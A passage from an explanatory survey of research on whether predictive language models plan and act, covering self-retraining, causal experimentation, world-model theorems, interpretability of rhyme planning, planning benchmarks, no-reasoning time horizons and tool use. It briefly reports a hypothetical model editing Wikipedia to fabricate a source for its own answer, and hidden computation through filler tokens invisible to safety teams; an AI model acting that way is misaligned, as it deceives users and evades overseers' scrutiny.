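Suppose the recordings come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with hearts, and half of those win, which makes a quarter of all players. The other half start with diamonds and win only if they choose diamonds twice more. A quarter of them do, which makes an eighth of all players. Winners who started with hearts therefore outnumber winners who started with diamonds two to one, so a model predicting a winner's first card is correct to give hearts a probability of 2/3 and diamonds 1/3.

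This is a poor way to play. The model usually avoids diamonds, the best opening, because random players who started with diamonds tended to make a losing choice later. If the model did start with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win, because every winner in the recordings who started that way did the same.

Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects this. A model that starts with diamonds a third of the time wins all of those games and half of the rest, so its wins are split equally between the two openings. After retraining on them, it starts with diamonds half the time. Further rounds raise this to 2/3 and then 4/5, doubling the odds each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in finite problems that end in success or failure, provided the original model gives every action some probability in every state. An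 action with zero probability would never appear in the model's games, so retraining could not make it more likely. Developers now widely train models on their own attempts, and this theorem suggests one reason this helps.

Douglas and colleagues also tested whether retraining reduces self-delusion, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, while the other five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew all 15. A network trained on their games could learn only the ten fixed settings, but it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. They then trained the network on its own attempts, labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. Their measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A network trained only on random switch flips succeeded 0.05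 per cent of the time. This suggests that nearly all of the skill came from the recordings and that practice mainly corrected the network's estimate of whether it had succeeded.

To study incoherence, they trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play to win against a random opponent. With a draw counting as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and to 0.83 after a second. But their measure of incoherence fell after the first round and then rose slightly above its starting value. This does not refute the theorem, under which incoherence is guaranteed to disappear only in the limit, but it leaves only weak evidence that lower incoherence caused the higher scores.

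Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models. They suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep both failures to limit how capable an agent built from a predictor can be.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Despite these failures, a network trained only on recordings can discover new things when it acts, at least in small artificial worlds. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate an expert who ran experiments, then tested whether the network could run its own.

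Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causes and effects. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and worked out which variable to set and to what value. The network learned to predict the expert's actions by behaviour cloning, without any reward.

To check that the network hadn't just memorised particular causes, the researchers trained it only on episodes where D had no effect on E, even indirectly. They then tested it in worlds where D was an important cause of E. The network had to run the experiments itself, detect an effect that was absent from training, and use it. It came close to the best possible reward.

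The network could also have scored well by following a simpler rule, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value of E. The researchers compared its choices with this rule and three others, two of which used only correlations. The choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of the four rules. In another test with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination of variables had not appeared in its training.

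The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. They described a set of objects in words. One property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's properties to find out which one mattered. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and the test used the third. The model could solve these cases only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that produced good performance on the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a carefully chosen prompt.

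What the expert knew explains why imitation led to false beliefs in the box game but not here. Lampinen and colleagues' expert started without knowing the causes and tried the variables in an order that didn't depend on them. In the terms of the box game, P(a | θ) was the same for every θ, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and a network that treats its own experiments as the expert's doesn't form false beliefs as a result. By the time the expert's actions did depend on the causes, the network could use the experimental results in the history. Recordings can therefore teach a network to act on hidden facts if they also show how to discover those facts.

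This matters for language models because their training text describes many experiments and their results. Lampinen and colleagues give scientific articles and accounts of debugging as examples.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds had only a handful of variables, no causal loops, and few possible experiments. They expect models trained actively to learn more robust strategies than models trained passively. They also say that hidden common causes remain a challenge for any learner, including human scientists.

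### What a competent policy must contain

Each of these papers examines whether a predictor can act well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a policy that acts well, and proves that if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, it must contain a world model. Anyone who can give the policy goals and watch its actions can recover an approximation of that model.

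The goals in the theorem are sequences of subgoals, and some goals let the policy choose between sequences. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot takes the option more likely to succeed, so an observer can infer from its choice which option that is.

In the proof, an observer estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by giving the policy a goal with two options. Over the next 50 times it takes action a in state s, the policy can aim to reach s′ either at most k times or more than k times, and it must commit to one option with its first move. If the true probability is 0.5, s′ should come up about 25 times, so a competent policy switches from one option to the other when k is near 25. The observer raises k step by step and estimates the probability from the value at which the policy switches.

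The policy need not be perfect. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, and let n be the depth, the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. Even for a policy with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.158 at depth 201. For rare events, the bound is weaker relative to the event's probability. With P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.021 at depth 51, twice the probability itself, so a policy can be competent by this standard without containing much information about unlikely outcomes.

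The theorem assumes that the agent follows a deterministic policy in an environment with fixed transition probabilities and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. It also requires the agent to be competent at many goals, which excludes single-game systems such as DQN.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy gives no useful bound on any single transition probability if the agent has only immediate goals, which must be met straight after the first action. To choose well between two actions, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

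An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. Even so, as the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment, and language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below 1/2. At a failure rate of 1/2, a policy could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would carry no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, with the error bound rising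 from 0.053 to about 0.079 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic policies in fully visible environments, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent can be less general than Richens and colleagues assumed.

The extension to hidden states is of limited use because it defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. The goals also have no time limit, and the agent can do as well as possible by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A coding agent that has to make a test pass has this kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't show that it must know how the program behaves on inputs the test doesn't cover.

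Neither paper shows that a policy containing a world model uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model. The theorem also doesn't imply that every world model belongs to an agent, so it doesn't rule out proposals such as Scientist AI to build predictors that do not act.

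## Tests for planning in models without tools

Only experiments can show whether trained networks plan. Some researchers have looked for plans inside language models while the models write. Others have given models planning problems with all tools switched off. If a model can only produce text and still plans well, tools can't be what made it a planner.

### Looking for a plan inside a network

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can look for plans in these hidden states by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. For example, the probe might learn to predict the word that the model will write eight tokens later. If it does well on new text, the hidden states contain information about that word.

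A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, although counting in twos needs no plan. They also cite evidence that probes can pick up information a network never uses.

Activation patching tests whether the information has an effect. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete rhyming couplets, including one with the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They then ran the model on a version ending in "fear", copied the hidden state of that last word into the "fright" run, and let the model continue. It wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", so the copied state had changed the rhyme. In steering, a related method, researchers push a hidden state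 in a chosen direction, such as from one rhyme towards another.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one. "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" calls for backward planning because the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows. "The capital of Texas is Austin" does not, because although a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

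### Rhymes, articles and short programs

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In this study, Anthropic researchers examined the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network from 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the original network.

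Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal also disappeared, so the planned word had shaped the words before it. The intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

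Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the readable copy of the model may have missed the features. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The study is therefore good evidence that this model sometimes plans a line of verse, but it doesn't show how often.

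Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, handled the same poem differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only when the model reached the last word. The model had improvised, choosing a word at that point to fit the sound and the theme.

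Yet the same small model planned when it wrote some short programs. One program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The correct code names the list, then adds a comma and an instruction containing the index 1, which stands for the second item. A feature for the later "1" was already active when the model predicted the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other programs, the model switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

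Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, drew a bolder conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They steered each model at the end of a couplet's first line. In one case, steering towards words like "light" changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the gap. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line had prepared for it.

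Ma and Rui's results are a reason to doubt that most of these models store a plan. They tested 14 models from three families with five pairs of prompts. In the larger models, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when the researchers replaced all the hidden states there, the rhyme changed in 67 per cent of continuations for Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7 per cent for any other model. Replacing the hidden states of the first line's last word often changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, including in 76 per cent of continuations for Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These models apparently refer back to that word, such as "fright", when they need a rhyme.

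Altering the hidden state of "fright" is much like altering the prompt, so even a model that improvised would choose a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues could steer all of their models at that last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The changed rhyme is therefore weak evidence of a plan for most of the 23 models. The test with the deleted first line is better evidence because it concerns the words before the rhyme.

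Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found less backward planning in couplets. The largest model usually wrote "an" when the next word should be "accountant", while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected models that had written "a". When steered toward a new rhyme in couplets, the larger models switched to it about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did.

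This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models. A difference between the two tests may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme while comparing the two versions of the second line. The steering favoured the new rhyme in both versions, so it could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of preparation over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night".

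The amount of planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's computation before its next output contains about later tokens. For text from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. Path-finding problems, where a wrong turn can lead to a dead end, produced comparatively more information about tokens further ahead. Like a probe, this method gives evidence of what information the network contains, but not of whether the network uses it.

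Ma and Rui also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. This suggests that training can produce some look-ahead inside the network, without a hand-written search like AlphaGo's.

### The rival explanation

A model might also carry information about later words without planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later words, even though it is useless for the present one. Under "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the present word also happens to help with later ones.

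Ordinary training allows both. Let ℓⱼ be the loss for the prediction at position j, and let θᵢ be the parameters as the network uses them at an earlier or equal position i. Later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones, so training adjusts the computation at position i using the sum

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

The first term improves the present prediction, and the others reward the network for preparing for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the later terms. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching, so the gap between its performance and an ordinary model's measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

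They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position the network receives a random number. The correct answer is usually that number, but sometimes it is a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute one at every position in case it needs them later. When 30 per cent of the positions required the sum, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

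On ordinary text, the small language model GPT-2 did little pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in one with 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third possibility, circuit sharing. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network tracks even squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers repeated the training and estimated what had produced this information. The immediate prediction had no clear effect, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, circuit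 sharing apparently more.

These findings weaken the evidence for planning from probes, since a network can carry information about the future as a by-product. They don't explain the rabbit experiment, in which suppressing a future word changed the words before it. The breadcrumbs account can also be compatible with planning. People often write "an" because they already have a noun in mind, so a network that infers the noun will predict "an" more accurately. Next-token prediction can therefore reward a little planning even if nothing rewards preparation for later words.

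Pretraining probably rewards planning only weakly. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during pretraining the text supplies the correct "an" even when the model has failed to predict it, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan. The evidence on chat training is only loosely consistent with this. Maar and colleagues found planning in models fresh from pretraining, and more of it in versions trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues likewise concluded that instruction training improved planning that was already there. Predictive models do seem to learn to plan on their own, but in these studies their plans usually cover only a few words.

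### Block-stacking and the early failures

Researchers have tested longer plans with problems from automated planning, the decades-old study of programs that make plans. In one of these, Blocksworld, blocks stand in towers on a table, and a hand can lift one block at a time if nothing is on top of it. If B is on A and the goal is to have A on B, a valid plan is to lift B, put it on the table, lift A and put it on B. A program can check that each step is legal and that the last one reaches the goal.

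From 2022 to 2024, several studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple problems of this kind. PlanBench, a common test set, included Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, each solvable in 16 steps or fewer. Researchers also replaced names such as "lift" and "block" with unrelated words or random strings, while keeping the rules the same. Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, but the language models failed almost completely on the renamed problems, and some early ones solved none.

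Critics concluded that the models were matching patterns in familiar text. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), whom Maar and colleagues quote, argued more generally that a language model can't do principled reasoning on its own because it takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the problem is. This argument is sound for a model that must answer immediately. It is weaker for a model that writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before an answer, because the model can use more tokens on a harder problem.

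### Language models against planning programs

The best models no longer fail at planning the way early models did. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026), 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and delivering goods by truck. Many of the problems were far larger than PlanBench's. The biggest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

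Each model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. The prompt also contained two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, so they could not run a search program or check a draft plan. Corrêa and colleagues verified every plan with a separate program and counted only valid ones.

For comparison, the researchers ran three planning programs, allowing each 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

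| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu. This lead depends on the choice of domains, so it is fairer to call Gemini competitive than better. In Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where the same patterns of action repeat, Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Gemini was ahead in Blocksworld, 34 to 29, but well behind in Rovers, 16 to 31.

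When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer, a drop of about 6 per cent, while GPT-5's total fell by 26 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's by 41 per cent. Familiar words evidently still help, but the strongest model depends on them little. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning traces for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The argument about constant time does not account for this extra computation.

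Its traces also showed that it often recognised a domain despite the random strings. For instance, it could identify Sokoban from the rules for pushing boxes around a grid. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains, so strategies from its training may have helped there. But renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by only seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised, so recognition can't account for most of its success. The experiment used new problems from existing domains, so it doesn't test planning in a newly invented domain.

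The models could produce long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5, for a lift-control problem, had 1,729. But some plans were longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from scratch, even when part of a tower was already correct. The test accepted any valid plan. No language model can guarantee that its plan is the shortest, so classical planners retain a decisive advantage on problems that require the shortest plan. A language model may also return an invalid plan, or fail to find a valid one when it exists.

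The planning programs also need much less hardware. They run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. A planning program is usually the sensible choice for a company that already has a formal description of its delivery problem. Language models are more attractive when the problem is described only in ordinary language.

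### Planning without a reasoning trace

In these tests, the models could work out their plans in writing. To find out how much they can do internally, researchers ask for an immediate answer and compare the results with the time people need for the same problems. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, popularised this measure with models that can reason in writing and use tools.

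In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Redwood Research put the time horizon for competition mathematics at 3.5 minutes when models worked without a chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. It estimated that this horizon was doubling about every nine months, and guessed that the best models could reach a horizon of several hours on similar problems when they reasoned in writing.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's newest model was probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using mathematics alone. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes on the same tests. The researchers had previously forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

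The new figure depends heavily on an assumption. The researchers fitted a curve of success against human working time to 31 short-answer tests. Astra scored about 98 per cent or more on ten of the tests in the full set, so the curve was nearly flat and its halfway point was hard to locate. The direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with a margin of error from 13 minutes to beyond the length of any task in the set. They then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary tests, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes and the upper limit was about five hours.

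When a reader questioned the assumption of zero scores, one of the researchers defended it as reasonable but conceded that it was "not super principled". Unlike the earlier models, Astra was told to answer from immediate recall, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.5 a little less exact.

The overall horizon measures more than planning, because the tests include school examinations and science questions that depend largely on knowledge. One of the tests closest to planning is the Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs in a few moves. Astra solved 70 per cent of these puzzles without a trace, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.5, but its horizon was only about 20 seconds on them and about a minute on chess puzzles. The horizon for the whole set fell to about a minute and a half when the success rate was set at 80 per cent instead of 50, even with the imaginary tests included.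 Astra's internal planning has clearly improved, but these results don't support the idea that it can silently plan for half an hour.

Extra tokens helped even when they had no useful content. The researchers added counting numbers to the end of each question, which gave the network more positions at which to compute before it answered. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent. Such filler would tell a safety team nothing about what a model intends. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same worry about planning that never appears in the text, though they saw little complex planning of this kind in the Qwen-3 models.

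### How much of the gain came without tools

Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 under the same conditions, without tools, so the increase from 0 to 205 solved problems can't have come from anything GPT-5 looked up or ran during the test. They think it probably came from training on problems that require reasoning, which for recent models involves reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't rule out that OpenAI used tools somewhere in that training. But a model that only writes text can now produce plans that were far beyond earlier models, so much of the gain in planning came without tools.

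These problems gave the model every relevant fact at the start, and nothing unexpected could happen while someone carried out the plan. But in repairing a program, as in the failing-test example, the next step often depends on an error message that a model without tools can't see.

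## Experiments that gave language models tools

A language model receives the error message from a failing test only if another program runs the test and passes the output to the model.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer gives a language model two tools, one that runs a test and one that edits a file. The scaffold first adds a description of each tool to the model's input, with the tool's name, a sentence about what it does and the arguments it takes. The scaffold then adds the user's request to fix a program that averages numbers.

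The model writes `{"tool": "run_test", "file": "test_average.py"}`. This is ordinary text and does nothing by itself. The scaffold detects the format, pauses the model, runs the test and adds the output, a division-by-zero error on line 12, to the model's input. On the next forward pass, the input includes both the model's request and the error message. The model then makes the repair described earlier, with a separate request for each edit and each test run. When the test passes, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the user instead of a request, and the scaffold ends the job.

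The exact format varies. The medical system in *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts one pair of markers around each request, another around the tool's reply and a third around the final answer, which ends the run.

The model chooses the tool, fills in the arguments and interprets the result, while the scaffold carries out every action that affects the outside world. The scaffold can block a request, hold it for a person's approval, or shorten a long output before passing it to the model. The model can end the job by writing a final answer, and the scaffold can end it after a set number of steps or at a set cost.

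Memory depends mostly on the scaffold. The network's parameters stay the same throughout the job, so all it has from earlier steps is the text the scaffold includes in its next input. This input has a maximum length, the context window, which a long debugging session can exceed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model used to summarise its work when the window filled. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each summary could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. An experimental feature of Codex now lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details such as an old test result.

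### Browsing by imitation

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. It replied with one command from a short list, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary contained. Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop or reached a limit on actions or quotations. The model then wrote an answer from its saved quotations.

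GPT-3 could not use this browser without further training, because it did not know the commands. The researchers recorded about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model on them by behaviour cloning. World of Bits had also used behaviour cloning in 2017, but GPT-3 could already read a web page and write a paragraph about it before this training. Nakano and colleagues consider pretraining crucial to their approach.

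They then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two of the model's answers, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The best system answered each question 64 times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit, the source of most of the questions, 69 per cent of the time.

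The model had 64 attempts at each question, so the 56 per cent does not mean that imitation alone matched the demonstrators. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68 per cent of the time. If preferences combine as Elo ratings do, the imitation-only model would have beaten the demonstrators about 37 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model helped less than the 64 attempts did, producing answers that people preferred to the imitation-only model's 58 per cent of the time.

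All of these comparisons left the browser in place. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75 per cent of the time and did better than GPT-3, which had no browser. But WebGPT had also received extra training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the browser alone.

Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever happened to try it. Their browser only let the model search and follow existing links, so the model could not edit a page directly, regardless of what its training had rewarded.

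### Acting from a few examples

A year later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to use tools without changing those parameters. They gave it a prompt with a few worked examples, in which a person had written out a repeating series of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought might break the question into parts or note that a search had found nothing useful. At each step, the model can either take an ordinary action or write a thought, which also counts as an action but changes only the model's own input.

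In the first tests, the model could search Wikipedia for an article, find a word in it, or finish with an answer. The tests used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two articles, and FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The researchers made the other prompts by deleting parts of the same worked examples.

| Worked examples in the prompt | HotpotQA (% correct) | FEVER (% correct) |
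|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Reasoning and actions | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Access to Wikipedia raised accuracy on FEVER but lowered it on HotpotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 200 of the model's attempts at HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could search. But other reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 per cent of failures, often because the model repeated the same thought and action. Unhelpful search results accounted for another 23 per cent. The best method on HotpotQA let the model search first. If it had no answer after seven steps, it switched to reasoning alone and took the most common of 21 answers. This scored 35.1 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for taking the most common answer without searching.

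Combining reasoning with actions helped more when the task itself was to act. ALFWorld is a text game about finding and using objects in a simulated house. Given ReAct prompts, each with two recorded games, a language model won 57 per cent of new games on average, and 71 per cent with the best prompt. With the best prompt that included actions but no thoughts, it won 45 per cent. A network trained from scratch on 100,000 expert games for each type of task won 37 per cent. In a simulated online shop, a model using ReAct bought a suitable product 40 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a model trained on about 1,000 recordings of people shopping and 60 per cent for human experts.

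Shunyu Yao, *ReAct*'s first author, later argued that earlier agents had lacked prior knowledge, and the ALFWorld result fits his argument. Two examples could hardly have taught the model where people keep desk lamps, so it must have learned such things in pretraining.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's performance. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples resembled the new task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Even replacing words with synonyms could lower performance. ReAct is open to this objection because it used separate examples for each of ALFWorld's six task types. The objection suggests that a prompted agent needed examples very close to its task, though it doesn't show that the model failed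 to act.

Prompting also required a large model. PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the other prompting methods. But after training on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any prompting method.

### Learning tool use from prediction

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a model to use tools by training it with the same objective as in pretraining. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Given a few examples for each tool, the model inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. Software ran the calls, and a filter kept those whose results made the next few words easier to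 predict.

Let L⁺ be the model's loss on the following text when it sees both the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a margin that the researchers set for each tool. The loss covers only the next five tokens, with weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so a result has to be useful almost immediately.

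One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Just before "29", the model inserts a call that divides 400 by 1,400, and the calculator returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.05 with the call alone and 0.7 with the result, while the other four tokens stay equally likely. The smaller of the two losses without a result comes from the probability of 0.05, so the reduction is

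5/15 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.05) ≈ 0.88

A margin of 0.5 would keep this call, and a margin of 1.0 would discard it.

The filter mostly kept sensible calls. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08, while a pointless division of 85 patients by 23, where the 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. But a search prompted by the headline "Catch this fast train to success!" scored 0.92 and returned facts about a pop song. The filter measures whether a result helps prediction, and results that do are usually, but not always, useful.

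The researchers then trained GPT-J to predict the same web text with the surviving calls and their results inserted. When the trained model writes the symbol that comes before a result, the scaffold pauses the model, runs the call and inserts the result.

"Toolformer" tested several versions of GPT-J on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. The original model scored 7.5 per cent, and further training on web text without tool calls raised this to 9.6. The version trained on text with tool calls scored 14.8 per cent with its tools switched off and 40.4 per cent with them on. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0 per cent.

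A prediction objective can therefore teach a model when to call a tool, without any reward for solving a task. But unlike ordinary pretraining data, the training data here depended on the model. The model proposed the calls and the filter selected them by their results, so in this limited sense, training used the consequences of the model's outputs.

Toolformer was barely an agent. Schick and colleagues allowed it one tool call per question, and its training data had no examples of using one tool's result as input to another. If a search returned nothing useful, the model could not search again with different words.

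### The same model with a different interface

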